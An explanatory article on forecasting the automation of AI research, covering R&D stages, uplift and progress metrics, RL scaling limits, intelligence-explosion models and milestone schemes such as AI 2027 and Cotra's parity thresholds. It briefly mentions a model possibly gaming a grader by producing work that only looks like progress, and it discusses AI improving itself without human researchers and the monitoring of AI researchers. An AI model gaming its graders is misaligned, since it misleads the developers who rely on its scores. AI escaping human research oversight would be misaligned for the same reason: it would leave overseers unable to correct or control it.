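# The automation of AI research as a series of thresholds

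## What AI research consists of and how its speed is measured

The automation of AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. That work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), runs from choosing ideas through writing code and running experiments to training the finished model. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". The early stages of this automation are now routine. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the leading AI companies use their own best models to help build the next ones, often before releasing those models to the public.

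The speed of AI research matters because the gains could compound. Better AI could do more of the research, which would produce better AI sooner and leave companies and governments less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. Forecasters therefore usually predict a date by which AI research will be automated. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Giving a date like this assumes that research is a single activity that AI either does or does not do.

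### One project from start to finish

Toner and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted description of what AI R&D consists of, because the field is new and changes quickly. Most attempts to describe it follow a project through its stages. In a hypothetical example, a team at an AI company notices that its model abandons long programming tasks halfway and wonders whether rewarding partial progress during training would fix this.

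The training in question is reinforcement learning (RL). Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then use RL, giving the model tasks whose results can be checked, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. The model attempts each task many times, a grader (usually a program, sometimes another model) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever led to high scores more likely. RL has been a main source of gains in reasoning and agent work since late 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the two years from about April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the turn to RL and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before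 answering, but the timing doesn't prove that they caused it. The gains may also flatten once RL takes up so much of the training budget that spending on it can no longer grow many times over.

The team has perhaps thirty ideas, and enough people and machines to test three. Choosing among them takes research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and how much weight their results deserve. AI has made some progress here. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases outdid human experts. Picking the better of someone else's two ideas is much easier than deciding what to work on in the first place.

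Next, the team designs the experiment. They will train two copies of a small model, one with the old reward and one with the new, on the same tasks for the same time, and then compare them on tasks neither has seen. Someone has to decide how small the models can be before the result stops being informative about the full-size model.

Then somebody writes the code for the new reward, the tasks and the graders, along with scripts that spread the work over many chips. AI helps most visibly with this step. One participant in the Georgetown workshop, who works at a leading AI company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand RL environments (each a task bundled with its grader), far more than he could have made by himself.

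Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program and waiting, but large runs need monitoring because chips fail and training that is going well can go wrong within hours. Chan and colleagues write that this monitoring relies on heuristics and on-the-fly interventions, and that there is little data so far on how well AI does it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company uses its own Claude models, gives one example. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation, and Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

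When the runs finish, the team analyses the results. If the model with the new reward scores higher, it may have learned to persist, or to produce work that looks half finished in a way that the grader scores highly. AI systems already draw the charts and pick out patterns across runs, but a person still usually decides which results to believe.

The last decision is whether to use the new reward in the company's next big model. Methods that work well on a small model can work less well on a large one, and a full-scale run costs too much to repeat routinely. In April 2026, for example, a group of Anthropic's AI agents far outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

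Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and allocate computing power; research engineers write and fix code, watch runs, build environments and collect data. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, gives a much finer breakdown, with six categories and over sixty tasks. Watching training runs is a subcategory with several tasks of its own, and the decision to scale up a training recipe is an example of a task that needs taste. Epoch AI divided tasks that need taste especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

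### Labour and computing power

Every stage of the project uses two inputs, research labour and compute. Research labour is the hours and skill of the people or AI systems doing the work, and compute is the computing power for experiments. If AI writes the team's code in an afternoon instead of a week, the comparison starts days earlier, but a ten-day training run still takes ten days, and other teams may be waiting for the same chips.

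How far can extra labour go if compute stays fixed? A rough formula appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research organisation:

research speed = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵

Both inputs are measured as multiples of their starting level. Doubling both doubles the speed of research, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46. The exponents are one author's guess, and the same author also finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible.

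A company can also use compute to make a more capable model without new ideas, by training on more chips for longer. The Redwood post attributes about a third of AI progress to bigger training runs and two thirds to better methods, or algorithmic progress. Faster research speeds up only algorithmic progress.

### Time horizon

The best-known measure of the models themselves is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a collection of mostly software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so one can estimate the length at which a model would succeed half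 the time. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019; Anthropic puts the more recent pace at about four months. The newsletter Understanding AI gives rounded horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12 hours refers to how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model works. Because succeeding half the time is not reliable, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the horizon at 80% success.

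The number is less precise than it looks on a chart. METR (2026) put the error at a factor of about two in each direction, more for the newest models, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Test tasks also leave out much of the invented project above. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

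### Four numbers that people confuse

A time horizon describes only how a model performs on a test. People use four different quantities to describe what happens when a company puts the model to work.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to calculate. Anthropic put its share above 80% in May 2026. But this measure counts every line equally, including lines that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, mentions colleagues who now generate diagrams of how the tasks in a project depend on one another, which are nice to have but not necessary for the research.

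Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers or engineers get done with AI than without it. The Redwood post defines this more precisely through a hypothetical trade in which a company loses all AI assistance but every employee does everything, including meetings, X times faster. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent to the trade. If the company were offered X times as many employees instead, X would have to be larger, because extra people cannot do much to speed up a chain of steps that depend on each other. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI tends to overestimate uplift, since people with AI take on extra tasks that AI happens to do quickly. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in value in a survey of people who use AI tools at work.

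The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of AI help. Labour uplift contributes to it but is usually much larger. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the connection as a chain in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour raises total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Scarce compute can reduce how much the extra labour raises total effort. Definitions of the multiplier also differ. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario from 2025, counts only algorithmic progress, so its multiplier is higher for the same company than one that also counts bigger training runs.

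To measure the share of tasks automated, one grades each task on a list like Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's automation levels run from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises and approves. The share therefore depends on which level is the minimum for counting a task as automated. An unweighted list also counts trivial and decisive tasks equally.

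An imaginary company illustrates how the four measures compare. Its researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else. They now produce four times as much code, the share of code written by AI is 90%, and AI does nothing for the other half of the job.

To get the labour uplift, Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the gain in code counts to the power of coding's share of working time. Four to the power of one half is 2, so the staff get twice as much done. (This assumes that the new code is as useful, line for line, as the old, which is generous.)

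With compute for experiments unchanged, that factor of 2 makes research 1.46 times as fast under the Redwood exponent. Only two thirds of progress comes from research, so capabilities improve about 1.3 times as fast (⅔ × 1.46 + ⅓). With the other exponents that the Redwood author finds plausible, the progress multiplier would be between 1.15 and 1.4.

Finally, suppose the company's list has sixty tasks, thirty of them coding, and that AI leads fifteen of the coding tasks and collaborates on the other fifteen. The share of tasks automated is then 50% if the threshold is level 3, 25% if it is level 4, and zero if it is level 5. The range can be even wider in real gradings. In Anthropic's for August 2026, the share was more than 90% at level 3 or above and zero at level 5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

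A journalist visiting the imaginary company could therefore write that AI does 90% of the work, that it has doubled productivity, that it speeds up progress by less than a third, or that it has not fully automated a single task, and could support each claim with the company's own numbers. These four measures need not change together. If AI learned to monitor training runs without help, the share of tasks it fully automates would rise, but the share of code it writes would stay the same.

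AI can speed up research before it can do all of it, so "when will AI research be automated?" doesn't have a single date as its answer. At the imaginary company, capabilities are already improving faster than they would without AI, while a person is still responsible for all sixty tasks. A single date could still be adequate if the remaining thresholds lie close together, or if the speedup before the last of them is too small to change a forecast. That depends on how long it takes to get from AI that writes nearly all the code to AI that runs the research alone, and on how much faster capabilities improve in between.

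## The case for reducing the forecast to two dates

A forecaster who gives one date for automated AI research still has to say how fast models will improve until then. In the two-date race, the forecaster also estimates when the gains from RL will flatten and considers which date comes first. This approach assumes that AI has been improving unusually fast for a reason that cannot last. If AI takes over AI research during the fast period, it can keep progress going after the gains from RL flatten. If the gains flatten first, models improve more slowly, which also delays automation because it depends on better models.

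*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons had begun to double every three and a half months. Its author guessed that they would return to the older seven-month pace during 2026 and 2027, once RL took up a sizable part of compute. If the fast pace lasted through 2027 instead, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months. The author thought this would be enough to make research inside AI companies about twice as fast, and that progress would then accelerate further.

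Increasing the horizon from 12 hours, its length in February 2026, to six months of work (roughly 1,000 hours) requires a little over six doublings. That takes just under two years at the fast pace and nearly four at the slow one.

### Why the gains from RL should flatten

When RL takes up 1% of a company's training compute, the company can multiply it by ten with little effect on its total costs. Suppose it does so every four months, while its total training compute starts at 100 units and grows fourfold a year. The numbers are then as follows.

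| Month | RL compute | Total training compute | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 159 | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 252 | 40% |
| 10 | 316 | 317 | almost 100% |

After about ten months, RL would need all the compute. The limit comes somewhat sooner because pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, also needs compute. Even if RL started at 0.1% of compute, it would reach the limit only five months later.

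From then on RL can grow no faster than the total. A tenfold increase, which used to take four months, now takes twenty.

The effect of this slowdown depends on how much a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, estimates this from charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, going from 20% to 80% correct took about 10,000 times as much RL compute, or four tenfold increases. That much growth takes 16 months at the early pace and more than six and a half years at fourfold a year. After flattening in this sense, the company still makes gains along the same curve, but about five times more slowly.

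Ord also makes the argument in terms of total training compute. Raising RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% adds less than a tenth to the total. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 times pretraining compute to 11 times, multiplying it by 5.5.

There may also be a ceiling that no amount of compute can get past. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas for the score a model reaches after RL with compute C:

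score = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

score = S + b × log(C/K)

In the first formula, S is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which half the possible gain is reached, and B is the steepness of the climb. The second formula has no ceiling. S is the score at a reference amount of compute K, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both formulas fit the measured runs almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only at amounts of compute that most researchers cannot afford. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models only the part of the curve before the ceiling, because its runs also barely constrained where the ceiling was.

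The ceiling also isn't the same for everyone. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit et al. found that training recipes differ in the performance they approach. They also found that small runs of a stable recipe predict how a large one will go, and checked this on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A company can therefore estimate its own curve fairly well, but outsiders mostly can't, which is why the two-date race rests mainly on the compute argument.

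### The forecast from 2025 and the evidence since

*How far can reasoning models scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a rough date for the flattening. OpenAI had said that it trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, released four months earlier, and almost certainly meant RL compute. The absolute amounts were less clear. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, cost about 20% as much as its pretraining, and that the figure for an Nvidia model was under 1%. If tenfold jumps continued every few months, RL compute would reach the limit of total training compute by about 2026, and progress might slow. Epoch AI acknowledged that better data and algorithms could sustain the gains.

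In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it trained Grok 4. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, with perhaps another jump or two in reasoning left before further scaling became expensive.

Evidence from 2026 about RL's share is indirect. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that the leading labs were concentrating on RL compute, and attributed major gains to it. In December, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer. Epoch AI had already placed the largest training runs above that level in 2025. So even some of the best models of 2026 had smaller training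 runs than the compute argument might suggest, and a company in that position may be able to expand RL by making the whole run bigger.

That would postpone the flattening, but not indefinitely. In May 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that the top labs could still increase their compute faster than the world as a whole, because other companies hold much of it. Within a few years, it said, the labs' growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. So the fourfold annual growth in the table could be too low for the near future and too high later. "Total" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI separates the compute in a company's final training run from everything the company uses for research and development, and RL could take a large share of the final run but a small share of the research and development compute.

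The returns are also disputed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that the estimate rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a comparison in which one RL method improved more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was cheap, so later methods probably gain more from each tenfold increase. In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reported steady log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps. That is good evidence against an early ceiling but not against the compute argument, since each further step up a log-linear curve takes ten times as much compute as the last.

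Epoch AI finds no sign in its index of benchmarks of the flattening that was expected by then. From the first reasoning models in September 2024 to June 2026, the best score rose in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The slope was almost the same before and after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, roughly halfway through that period. The one hint of a slowdown elsewhere came from a reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, who noticed that horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their older, slower growth after o3, although horizons at 50% had not.

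However, an index of overall capability cannot settle the matter, because it mixes RL with everything else. RL's contribution has certainly been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text). On a combined measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Some of o3's advantage comes from thinking longer before it answers, which RL made worthwhile. Both comparisons draw on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, which warns that loss does not reflect the RL stage at all.

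Meanwhile, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If the returns to RL began to shrink last spring, better pretraining could have hidden the decline. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards most other methods as ways of harnessing intelligence that pretraining supplies. On that view, a stronger base model might also allow new gains from RL just as the old ones run out. The arithmetic behind the flattening still holds, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the flattening has begun.

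### Different skills, different dates

RL needs a grader, so it works best where a program can check the answer. In the research project described earlier, tests can show within minutes whether the code for the new reward runs, but there is no comparable check on whether the team chose the right three ideas out of thirty. RL on coding could therefore be well into its expensive phase while RL on research taste has hardly started. A company could then still multiply its spending on research taste many times over without much effect on its total spending.

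The measured curves also differ by subject. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* used results from smaller amounts of compute to forecast results at up to twice the compute. These forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Microsoft AI trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding and using software tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined the three.

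Developers may run short of RL environments for some skills before others. Epoch AI worried in 2025 that developers would struggle to find enough varied, difficult problems. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic now has thousands of RL environments, but evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. For the race, a flattening of progress matters only in the skills AI still lacks for research. Slower gains in competition mathematics, for example, would delay automation very little if the missing skill were choosing experiments.

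### Why full automation could be a turning point

The other date matters because of a feedback loop. Better AI software does not create more researchers while people do the research, but once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for the next improvement. But improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

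In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examine whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI can do every task in AI R&D. They hold the number of chips constant from that threshold. In their simplest model, the chips at first run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

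If the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. The total stays under 8 months however many doublings follow, so in the model software improves without limit within 8 months. In reality, physical limits would slow it at some point, and nobody knows how far above the first fully automated systems those limits lie.

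Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the work needed for each doubling more than doubles. Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With the same first doubling and an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

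The best-documented estimate comes from image recognition, where r was about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Allowing for other kinds of improvement, Eth and Davidson guessed 1 to 4 for AI software in general. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers kept getting more chips for experiments and the AI researchers in the model would not. This objection is serious because, if growing compute produced much of the past progress, the historical figures overstate what labour alone can achieve.

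They reply that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need, and that small experiments can stand in for some large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. They suggest using part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the length of its runs to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain for a larger model. These workarounds are plausible but untested at the scale that matters. The range for r includes 1, so crossing the threshold makes a self-sustaining acceleration possible but not certain.

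### Why the change could come suddenly in software

A date summarizes a change well only if the change is quick. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) compares three areas in which AI could improve AI: software, chip technology and chip production. It dates the transition by comparing how much 1% more AI workers would increase the pace of progress with how much 1% more human workers would. The transition begins when the extra AIs add a tenth as much as the extra people, and ends when they add nine tenths as much. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the time between them could range from months to decades.

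Software has the shortest delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and adjusting it afterwards takes much less. A new chip technology takes many months to reach the factories and produce a stock of chips, while a new factory takes years to build. Software work is also less varied, leaves more data to learn from and happens entirely on computers, so AI could take over its tasks closer together in time.

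The jump in speed could also be largest in AI software. A leading lab had only a few hundred people working on AI software at the time, and automation might give it the equivalent of millions. Estimates of the initial speedup range from 2 to 20 times, and Forethought calls them very speculative. Chip production would gain least at first, because factories take time to build even with more researchers. A single automation date is therefore easier to defend for AI software than for the AI industry as a whole. Forethought still expects several gradual transitions, with the one in software being the most sudden.

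### What two dates offer and what they assume

Reducing the forecast to two dates turns a vague argument about the future of AI into a precise question: will AI be doing all of AI R&D before growth in RL compute has to slow to the growth rate of total compute? Someone with access to a company's records could eventually check the answer, since the records would show RL's share of compute and it would be fairly plain whether the research still needed people.

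The two dates also help planners decide what to do. If automation is likely to come first, companies need their precautions in place before it arrives. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit in advance not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, without strong security, monitoring of the AI researchers and outside approval. If flattening is likely to come first, companies have more time to build those safeguards, and a forecast that extends the rapid growth of 2024 to 2026 in a straight line is probably too fast.

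This assumes that AI speeds up progress very little before the automation date. That could be true, since the imaginary company whose AI wrote 90% of its code improved its models only about 1.3 times as fast. But a substantial speedup before full automation would move both dates. Better RL methods would postpone the flattening, better models would bring automation closer, and the acceleration that the automation date is supposed to mark would already have begun.

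Eth and Davidson don't make this assumption. They expect AI that can do most research tasks to come before AI that can do all of them, and to speed up software progress considerably because people could concentrate on the remaining tasks. *METR Time Horizons* puts the turning point earlier still, at about a doubling of research speed, which a company could reach with its human researchers still at work. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what will happen each year and still name different winners of the race, because one starts counting when research speed has doubled and the other when AI can do every research task.

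## The case for a sequence of named milestones

The two forecasters could settle their disagreement by using separate names for the doubling of research speed and the automation of every research task, then forecasting a date for each. Milestone schemes do this for the whole process by breaking the automation of AI research into steps, each with its own test. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, notes that definitions matter more as powerful AI gets closer. For a forecaster who expects it within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

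### Four milestones from 2025

The best-known scheme, from AI 2027, starts with the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder. Each copy must also finish tasks 30 times faster than that coder, and the company must be able to run 30 copies per human researcher on 5% of its compute. For a company with 200 researchers, that is 6,000 copies. People would still choose the experiments, so an SC would most likely work in large teams under elite human scientists.

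AI was a long way from this in 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from a hypothetical AI that beats nearly all human attempts at a set of short research engineering tasks, and lists what it would still have to learn. The AI would need to finish month-long projects, change programs of more than half a million lines, work from a vague description with no ready-made tests, handle several projects that depend on each other, and learn methods specific to one company. The forecast adds requirements for speed and cost only after these.

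The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing and interpreting experiments. The 2025 definition again requires 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is far better at AI research than any human. Its required lead depends on the gap between the company's median and best researchers, counted in doublings. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, which is a gap of two doublings. The SIAR must then be twice that gap, or four doublings, above the best researcher, which makes it 16 times as good as the best and 64 times as good as the median. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must be similarly far ahead of the best and median members of each profession at every cognitive task.

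### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same forecasters published a more detailed replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. It divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage, the automation of coding, ends with the automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters originally predicted when this would happen by extrapolating time horizons, adjusting for slower growth in compute and for AI's own help with research. They then had to guess what horizon an AC needs. According to a comment on the update from the AI Futures Project, in spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thought an AC must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take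 a person one year, while Eli Lifland, a co-author, thought the tasks must take a person 125 years.

With guesses that far apart, the AI Futures Project looked for a better method, and since August 2026 it has given most weight to coding uplift, which is labour uplift for coding alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this number doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings.

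The second stage, the automation of research taste, ends with a SAR. Its length depends on how much the AC speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves with further progress.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. This is the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson studied, but here it runs mainly through research taste. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, the results make AI software more efficient, and more efficient software produces AI with better taste. The loop accelerates only if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

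With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, improvements in research taste alone fell somewhat short of creating a self-sustaining loop. Each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, although the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Progress in the third stage could still be quick, because growth in compute and further gains in coding would also help.

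The model keeps SIAR and ASI as milestones in this stage and adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) between them. A TED-AI can match or beat top human experts at almost any mental task. It could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them at once with half of the country's AI compute. The forecasters describe their step from research skill to general skill as very rough.

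The model uses the same formulas in all three stages, and its AI speeds up research well before the AC arrives. So the milestones mark points on a continuous curve where the forecasters expect something different to start driving progress, and using them doesn't require assuming sudden jumps.

### Losing the humans or losing the machines

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers what would happen to a whole field's output if all the people disappeared, or if all the machines did. This scheme has no milestone for a superhuman coder or researcher.

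Removing all the people from farming would reduce output by 100%, because tractors don't plough by themselves. Removing the machines would probably reduce it by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other, so a large loss from removing the machines is not evidence that machines could farm without people.

A field reaches adequacy when machines can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the humans. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best agree with the computer's moves.

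Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems. The six resulting milestones are adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research, and the same three in AI production. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI R&D as the point where firing all the technical staff of the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. That point lies between parity and supremacy.

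The production milestones cover a part of the process that the AI Futures Model leaves out. It doesn't model the automation of chip design or chip production, and adjusts its forecasts by judgement instead.

### How one system can pass one test and fail another

The SC and the 2025 SAR have to match a person at their job and also meet requirements for speed and numbers. The tests for AC and parity instead compare two versions of a company, one without its people and one without its AI. The two kinds of test can produce very different results for the same system.

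Imagine a company whose engineers would finish 100 coding projects a month without AI. Its AI can't choose experiments at all. In coding, it is extremely fast at most of the work but bad at the rest, such as tracing failures that nobody has seen before. This hard part used to take up 5% of the engineers' time. Now they do nothing else, and the company finishes 2,000 projects a month. If the engineers left, the AI would keep getting stuck on the hard part and finish only 110.

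| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 110 projects with only AI, 100 with only engineers | Pass |
| Cotra's 25% limit, applied to coding | Output falls by 94.5% without engineers | Fail |
| Supremacy in coding | 110 projects without engineers, 2,000 with them | Fail |
| Superhuman coder | 110 projects with only AI, about 90,000 required | Fail |
| Adequacy in AI research | Research stops when nobody chooses the next experiment | Fail |

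The AC result is the odd one because the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, yet it would lose almost everything without the engineers. Losing the AI would be very slightly worse, at 95%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland also says that humans are still useful after AC and that the engineers in the comparison have to work without AI. The forecasters' description of AC as "full automation of coding" therefore suggests more than the test requires.

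The 20-fold uplift at the imaginary company is Kokotajlo's estimate for AC, and the full model's median estimate is 32-fold. A reader commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* wondered whether AI could make development 10 or 100 times faster before companies could lay off their engineers. The forecasters expect at least a 10-fold speedup for coding.

The 90,000 projects in the SC row are the engineers' 100 multiplied by 30 for speed and by 30 for numbers, on the generous assumption that all the engineers are as good as the best one. Lifland calls SC only "somewhat stronger" than AC despite the gap of several hundredfold, probably because AI quickly gets faster and cheaper once it can do a task at all. In 2025, Lifland's median estimate was that meeting the speed and cost requirements would take about seven months of progress at the 2024 rate.

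The reverse is also possible. Another AI might do every research task, including choosing experiments, at a hundredth of human speed. It would reach adequacy in AI research but fail the AC test badly.

A reader objected to the AI Futures Project that no company is likely to face the choice in the AC test, and that one that lost either its engineers or its AI would fall behind its rivals. The project conceded the weakness but said that the alternatives had all seemed worse. The test does at least avoid a problem with comparing AI to a person, which is that AI doesn't do a job the way a person does. It may be hundreds of times better at one half of the job and useless at the other.

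### Why SAR means something else in 2026

SAR kept its name in the AI Futures Model, but its definition changed. It now compares AIs with a human team in which everyone has the research taste of the company's best researcher. The AIs have to do as well as that team, but they don't have to be 30 times faster or 30 times more numerous. Matching the best human taste is enough, despite the word "superhuman" in the name.

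The new definition also separates taste from coding. A SAR must qualify as an AC using up to 5% of the company's compute for coding, and must reach the required level of taste using 1%. The coding allowance is larger because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

The change was probably made because the two forecasts work differently. In 2025 the forecasters assigned one progress multiplier to each milestone, 5 for an SC and 25 for a SAR. An AI's effect on progress depends on how many copies run and how fast, so the definitions had to fix both. The newer model calculates the effects of coding labour and research taste separately and no longer needs a complete package at each milestone.

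A SAR forecast from 2025 and one from 2026 therefore refer to different events, and the 2026 event is easier to reach. Someone who compares the dates without checking the definitions could mistake the new definition for a change in the forecasters' views. The 2026 SAR is still more demanding than Cotra's parity in AI research, because parity requires AI to outperform only the staff that companies actually have.

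### What limits progress at each step

The main argument for a sequence is that each milestone changes what holds research back. While people write the code, experiments have to wait for engineers. An SC would almost eliminate that wait. AI 2027 estimated that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about 5 times faster, because the company would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. In the newer model, as Lifland recalled on AXRP, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold.

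Better taste helps a team get more from a limited number of experiments. Suppose the team with thirty ideas can test only three, and three of the thirty would work. A team that picks at random finds 0.3 good ideas per round on average, while a team that always picks correctly finds 3, ten times as many with the same compute. Faster coding can't achieve this when compute limits the team to three tests. Lifland accepts that taste must have a limit too, but treats it as a multiplier on compute, so if taste is five times better, each experiment is worth five times as much. This is why the forecasters expect any very fast acceleration to come mostly from taste.

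Once AI has both skills, human judgement no longer limits research. The pace then depends on compute and on whether taste improves faster than good ideas run out. Cotra's production milestones extend the argument to hardware. AI could reach supremacy in research while still depending on people to build the chips and run the power plants it needs for more compute.

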